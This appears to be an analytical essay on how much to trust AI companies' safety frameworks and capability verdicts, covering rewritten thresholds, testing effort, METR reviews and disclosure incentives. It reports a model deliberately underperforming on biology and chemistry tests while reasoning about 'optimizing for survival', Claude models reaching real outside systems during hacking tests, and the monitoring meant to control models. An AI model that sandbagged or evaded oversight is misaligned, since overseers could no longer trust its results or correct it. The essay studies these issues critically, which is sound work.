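A company can avoid crossing a danger threshold by rewriting it. By August 2026 Anthropic had rewritten two of its thresholds, including the one for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that its models may significantly help threat actors but don't meet the new threshold.

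The new wording probably changed the verdict. If a model may provide significant uplift, Anthropic would have struggled to rule out that it "significantly helps" under the old wording, and would have had to publish at least a cannot-rule-out result. Under the new wording, the same evidence led to a reassuring result. This is like moving the bar from 1 to 2 in the example, so "not crossed" is less reassuring than before.

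There is also a good case for the change. Almost any model that knows a lot of biology might "significantly help" someone, and a threshold that every strong model crosses doesn't help identify the ones that need exceptional precautions. If a shortage of experts prevents most groups from designing new weapons, a model that could replace those experts is the more important danger. Anthropic's rewording also follows the measures it had already taken for Mythos 5, so the company may not have gained much from it. Still, The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026.

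Anthropic published the sentence about significant uplift, so a careful reader can apply the old wording and reach the old verdict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for revealing "rather alarming" information that it didn't have to disclose, and was somewhat reassured, provided that it hadn't left out the worst. A company that changes a threshold could make the comparison easier by publishing its verdict under both definitions for a year or so, so that readers could see whether a reassuring result came from the model or the new definition.

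Among other changes to its thresholds in April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would consider releasing a model at the Critical level if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The reasoning behind the second change is that withholding a model protects nobody if people can get the same ability elsewhere. OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards in that case only if the company announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise. The last two conditions depend on OpenAI's assessment of its competitors, and the cases of GPT-2 and Mythos suggest that developers often get such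 assessments wrong.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after its first announcement about Astra, it still described the revision as future work. It then judged Astra's hacking ability against the definition of Critical that it had published 16 months earlier, before it knew what the model could do. That makes the verdict in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) more trustworthy than one based on a definition written that summer.

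### Testing less hard

A company can also keep the same threshold but test less thoroughly. Suppose hurried testing reveals only half of dangerous models' ability, so their average score falls from 2 to 1, while safe models have no further ability to reveal and still average 0. With the threshold at 1, a model that sets off an alarm has a 44% chance of being dangerous, and a model that passes has a 13% chance. With careful testing, those chances are 57% and 4.5%. Hurried testing therefore makes both alarms and reassurances less reliable, whereas raising the threshold makes alarms more reliable.

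Proof that a company had done this deliberately would probably have to come from inside, because half-hearted and thorough testing can produce similar tables of scores. Outsiders can, however, check whether the model failed anything. Painter distinguishes exploring what a model can do from finding its limits, which requires giving it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail. Only the second kind of test supports a claim that a model lacks an ability.

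Tests are often weak simply because strong ones are hard to build. METR spent months designing AI research tasks that would take an expert a full working day, and by early 2025 models already did about as well on them as experts did in their first two hours. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its clearest tests no longer register improvements. Without a harder test, even a company acting in good faith can't show where its model's limits are.

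The model may also do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that it sometimes did so on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Under OpenAI's framework, testers must overcome this behaviour or assume the highest score the model might plausibly have achieved. This behaviour is another reason to discount a low score near a threshold, even if the company is acting in good faith.

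### Reading the duties narrowly

OpenAI accepted in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex should count as High for hacking, and then argued about what that required. For this level, its framework lists safeguards against malicious users and safeguards against the model itself acting against the company's wishes. OpenAI needs the second kind before "large-scale internal deployment", because a model good at hacking could disable the systems that OpenAI uses to control it.

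Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the second kind of safeguard. OpenAI replied that it owed those safeguards only if high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI had already said in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

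The framework's wording partly supports each side. The entry for High hacking ability includes the words "in conjunction with", but only in the column that describes the danger. The column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. A drafter could easily have thought the first column explained the second, so OpenAI's account of a drafting mistake is plausible. OpenAI also published its interpretation in the system card, where critics could find it.

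OpenAI could also have accepted the duty and tried to meet it by arguing that the model lacked autonomy. The framework lists this among the arguments that can show the company is protected from its own model, as long as tests support it. Meeting the duty this way would have been difficult, because OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also admits that its monitoring of how staff used the model was not good enough to satisfy the standard.

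The evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that it had shown no long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts agreed. Its failure on all of Irregular's multi-stage challenges supports this. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and the Midas Project pointed out that a weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks alone.

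OpenAI used a different standard of proof for each ability. It could not rule out High hacking ability, so it assumed that the model had it. It also could not properly test for long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model lacked it. The company had spent months building safeguards against malicious users, while its safeguards against the model itself were unfinished. That fits the idea that companies are more cautious when caution is easy. It also fits an innocent explanation, since OpenAI considered misuse the more immediate danger and worked on it first. Either way, the reassuring conclusion about autonomy deserves much less credence than the precautionary one about hacking.

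OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules. It declared the model Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. A defender could say that in August OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that by September it had worked out which safeguards were needed. Still, someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 might have expected more than a partial pause.

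The Codex dispute carried legal risk because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have. Violations can cost millions of dollars. The state's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported. The penalties should help readers by discouraging false reassurances, but they also make a demanding framework riskier to publish, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

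In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet "baseline legal requirements". It is now OpenAI's official framework under the California law and supports its compliance with EU rules. There are good reasons to do this, since a single document can satisfy several laws, and a company may want to hold itself to a higher standard than regulators do. But the thresholds OpenAI cites when it calls a model High or Critical are in the Preparedness Framework, which is now a different document from the one it offers to regulators.

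## How much is a finding of no danger worth?

Even if every developer applied its thresholds honestly, reassuring results would need more support than alarming ones. Testers need to see a model break into a browser only once to know that it can. If it fails, they know only that it failed that time, with the instructions, tools and hours they gave it. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, they also have to show that a better attempt would have failed.

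### How good was the search?

Anthropic ran into this problem in the summer of 2026. A misconfiguration had connected some of its hacking tests to the open internet, and Claude models had gained access to outsiders' real systems, although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 test transcripts, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

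Anthropic was probably just as sincere in July as in September, but its first search missed the fourth incident, while its second would very likely have found a fifth if there had been one. However, a Claude model did the reviewing in the second search, and it may share blind spots with the models it was checking.

The same reasoning applies to a capability test. As in the earlier example, the reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. The developer reports every result honestly, and only the share of dangerous models that the test catches varies.

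| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 12% |
| 80% | 67% | 5% |
| 95% | 70% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 71% | 0.3% |

Better testing barely changes the weight of an alarm, which is limited by false alarms, but it changes the weight of a reassurance by a factor of about 40. So a reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried can still learn a good deal from an alarm, but can't tell whether a reassurance is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

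A small chance that the test is broken also limits how reassuring a pass can be. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that something makes the test pass every model, such as a faulty set-up or a model that deliberately hides its ability. Even if the test is otherwise perfect, a pass only divides the odds of danger by ten, so the reader's 20% estimate of danger falls to 2.4%. Repeating the test a hundred times wouldn't help, because a broken test would pass the model every time, but a different kind of test might.

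If testers run a model 1,000 times and never see it sabotage a task, they can be 95% confident only that it does so less than about three times in 1,000. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still sabotage up to about 3,000 of them. Even that estimate assumes that the test resembles real work and that the model can't tell the difference.

Independent testers face these limits too. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR couldn't establish the bound. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on the trend in earlier models, mistakes it had seen and a little extra information from Anthropic. That judgment is reasonable,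 but much weaker than one based on seeing the model reach its limits.

### What self-interest does to the search

A company can search badly for danger without cheating. An alarming score gives the testers their answer, but after a low score someone has to decide whether to spend another week trying to raise it, and the company is better off if they stop.

The effort testers put in can affect a score more than the choice of model does. In early 2025 Anthropic ran two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. The newer model scored 0.24 and the older one 0.21. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable, and differences in set-up may well explain some of the gap. Still, METR's score for the older model was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, ten times the difference between the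 two models in Anthropic's tests.

Google DeepMind changed one of its own scores even more. Its only test of AI research ability at first gave the model one attempt at each task, and the model scored about 0.15. When DeepMind recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. The higher figure is closer to what matters in practice, because a researcher can run a model several times and keep the best answer.

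The company also chooses which version of the model to test. In early 2025, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, compared developers' practices. OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both before and after adding safeguards. Anthropic had published results only from a "low-refusal" version, which it didn't define, and Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. Meta had published only a sentence saying it had detected no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1.

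To show why both kinds of test matter, FAR.AI ran a small trial on four models. It didn't have versions of the models without safeguards, so it measured their knowledge with chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger a refusal. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
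|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Judged by the last column alone, o1 looks as harmless as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but o1 had far more knowledge and would be more dangerous if someone got past its refusals. The middle column alone doesn't show the difference between o1 and GPT-4o. These models are old now, and FAR.AI called its cut-offs for "safe" arbitrary, so the trial illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

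Even with good scores, a company has to explain how they lead to its verdict, and in 2025 developers often didn't. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the company's four biology tests, and OpenAI considered the fourth too easy to be of much use. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of its High threshold but still below it, without explaining which result put them below. It also wrote that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although one of them had solved 70%, and it didn't specify what would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind supported its verdict on the biological risk of Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and no human scores for comparison. Anthropic published many scores for Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't say which ones had put it below the threshold.

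Any of these verdicts may have been right, but nobody outside the companies could have worked them out from the published scores. The Astra card was better in this respect because it gave an expert threshold for each main biology test.

Wording can lean the same way. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic summarised a staff survey about whether its models could automate research, and counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake is small, but staff have the least reason to look for mistakes that favour their company. Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration best explained the break-ins, and that the break-ins didn't show that Claude had the wrong goals. Both the misconfiguration and wrong goals could have contributed, and Anthropic later retreated from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei agreed the company could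 have handled it better.

### METR's review of a low-risk claim

In August 2026 Anthropic judged that the models it had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR checked this judgment, one of the most consequential reassurances any developer has given. The result was already slightly unwelcome for Anthropic, which had rated the risk "very low" in February.

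Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes three main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. The second is that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive hidden misalignment, judging by earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the methods Anthropic actually used in training, and its tests of the finished models. The third is that if a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

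Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

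The doubt about the methods is the most damaging point. If Anthropic would have reported "low" whether the risk was low or high, its report has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a reader should learn almost nothing from it. The change from "very low" to "low" suggests the methods respond to something, so the report is probably more informative than that, but the review gives little reason to think it is much more so.

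METR's own reason for agreeing was that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. That reason won't last, because developers make their models more capable every few months. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, alignment training and safeguards are supposed to keep it safe, and METR didn't rely on either.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for future work, so its criticism is somewhat against its interest and deserves a little extra credence. METR also exists because its staff worry about dangerous AI, so a cynic wouldn't expect it to agree that the risk was low.

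### When an outsider agrees

METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on two of Anthropic's other reassurances. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, as well as for the missing answer. It also objected that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced researchers.

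METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. So a reassurance can become more credible over time, provided that people would notice if it were wrong. Users would notice if a model could run a laboratory by itself, but they might well miss one that was hiding something.

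In November METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had read the private version of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

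The public sentence was probably true, and Anthropic privately thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public version would have left readers more confident than the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's estimate for October was also about two, though most of its team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders can't check METR's figures properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, and anyone worried about a race between AI companies should want some of that evidence kept secret. The public still has to trust METR's judgment,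 but that is better than trusting Anthropic's, since METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. Redactions needn't be this heavy. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

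An outsider's agreement is worth less if it relies on the developer's data. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. If Anthropic's testers had failed to bring out one of the model's abilities, METR would probably have missed it too.

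In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance to make such differences visible. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at the first level and considered the top two not yet feasible. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, which looks like a move towards the second level.

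### What makes a reassurance believable

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, which is a reason not to treat every self-serving statement as suspect. A company whose model is safe will report that it is safe, and so will a company that is hiding something. If most models are safe, most reassurances will be true, even from a biased developer. In the earlier example, where the developer suppressed half of its flags, 760 of its 880 reassuring reports were correct.

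Going from an 80% to an 86% chance of safety is a small gain, though. A reassurance can carry more weight if the test improves or if the developer withholds fewer results that flag danger. Either change helps, but a reader needs both to gain much. The table shows the chance of danger after a reassurance, starting from 20%.

| | Test catches 80% of dangerous models | Test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
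| Developer buries half of its flags | 14% | 12% |
| Developer reports every flag | 5% | 1.4% |

If readers expect a company to withhold half of what it finds, a much better test makes its finding of no danger barely more reassuring. If they expect it to report everything, a finding of no danger lowers their estimate of the chance of danger to 5% with the original test and 1.4% with the better one.

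Checkable detail makes it harder for developers to hide warnings from their tests, for the same reason it made companies' good-news forecasts credible to investors. If publishing scores, prompts and the number of attempts cut the share of warnings that are hidden from half to a tenth, the chance of danger after a reassuring result would be 7% instead of 14%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such detail should include for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and produced a checklist for grading developers' reports. Its items include which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active, how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how many times they ran the test, and how human experts did on it. Some of these details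 would help people who want to build weapons, so the team suggests giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement about them.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could run a weak test, describe it perfectly and do well on the checklist. But the description would let readers see that the test was weak.

The most valuable question on the checklist may be which result would have "ruled in" or "ruled out" the dangerous ability, and whether the developer decided that in advance. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the company would have called the model safe whatever it scored. The reassurance leaves a 14% chance of danger, the same as if the company had hidden half of its flags. A company that says beforehand that a score above 50% will count as dangerous, and then reports 30%, removes that doubt. OpenAI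 couldn't have done this for o3's hacking ability in 2025, because it hadn't decided, or at least hadn't published, how much success was "sufficient".

A developer's reassurance is also more credible if it has published unwelcome findings before, because a company that buries its flags rarely has such a record. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate of danger and thinks a developer is equally likely to report every flag or to bury nine in ten. A reassuring report would lower the estimate to 13%. If the developer had published an alarm about an earlier model, the chance that it reports every flag would rise from 50% to 91%, and its next reassurance would lower the estimate to 7%. But if its last ten reports were all reassuring, the chance that it reports every flag would fall to 8%, and an eleventh reassurance would lower the estimate only to 18%. This is a little harsh on companies with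 a long history, since their early models were too weak to be dangerous and there was nothing to report.

Anthropic has such a record. In its August Risk Report alone, it disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for contractors' chats for eleven months, as The Next Web reported, and that it had an unreleased model it didn't plan to ship. Mowshowitz also points to a case in which AI agents worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and another in which Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Such specific admissions are good evidence of candour but, as in Dziuda's model of the biased expert, they don't show that nothing worse was left out.

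Penalties give companies another reason not to hide an alarming test result. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. A company that saw a one in ten chance of getting caught would expect to lose at most $100,000 per violation, which is tiny compared with the sales of a leading model, so the risk of investor lawsuits or of an employee speaking out probably deters companies more than the fine does.

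The law also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. That is fair, but it means that SB 53 punishes lies and not poor searches. A law like this can move a company from the top row of the table above to the bottom one, but not from the left column to the right, because testers who honestly miss a danger haven't broken the law.

### When a company publishes nothing

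In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately explained why sellers shouldn't be able to hide bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose each developer knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and can publish it at no cost but can't falsify it. If customers assumed that a model without a score was average, at 50, every developer with a higher score would publish. Only those below 50 would stay quiet, so customers would lower their guess to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 would then publish, and so on, until customers assumed that any model without a published score had the lowest possible one.

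The argument fails if customers can't tell whether the developer has a score. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for managers when investors don't know whether the managers have private information. Suppose only 60% of developers test their models. Customers would then reasonably value a model without a score at about 39, so a developer that tested its model and got 30 does better by staying quiet and letting people think it never ran the test. Developers can hide fewer bad results as testing becomes more common. If 90% of them tested, customers' estimate would drop to 24, and the developer with a 30 would publish it.

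xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 came without a model card or any other safety report. Researchers at rival companies criticised this, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had run tests for dangerous capabilities. So outsiders knew that results existed and that xAI hadn't published them, which is the situation in which Grossman and Milgrom would expect bad news. When the model card appeared in August, it showed Grok 4 scoring well above human experts on virology troubleshooting. Other developers' leading models were beating experts on similar tests by then, so xAI may simply have been in a hurry. A reader who had treated the silence as a mild alarm would still have been closer to the truth than one who had ignored it.

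Developers also choose whether to test at all. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite pointed out in 1985 that, because sellers have this choice, a rule forcing them to disclose their test results can backfire. Without the rule, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so sellers test their products and publish the results to clear themselves. With the rule, buyers can assume a silent seller hasn't tested, so they have no reason to suspect the worst, and a seller can avoid bad news by not testing.

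Penalties that apply only to known dangers have the same effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a perfect test costs almost nothing. If the test finds a danger, the developer must spend $100 million on safeguards. If the developer doesn't test and the model is dangerous, it expects to lose $30 million, while the public loses far more. Testing costs the developer $20 million on average and not testing costs it $6 million, so it won't test.

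If an untested model must have the safeguards too, the calculation reverses. Not testing then costs $100 million, while testing still costs $20 million on average. The 2025 rule that led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 worked roughly like this.

SB 53 deals with part of the problem by requiring the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A covered company can no longer release a model like Grok 4 without a report. But each company still writes its own framework and chooses its own tests, so it can comply with a short report on easy tests.

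The omission of a particular risk is harder to notice than a missing report, because a system card looks complete whatever it leaves out. Since OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk, it would leave a persuasion verdict out of the Astra card whether or not Astra was dangerously persuasive. That omission therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives readers no reason to become more or less worried about persuasion. A missing verdict on hacking would be informative, because OpenAI normally publishes one.
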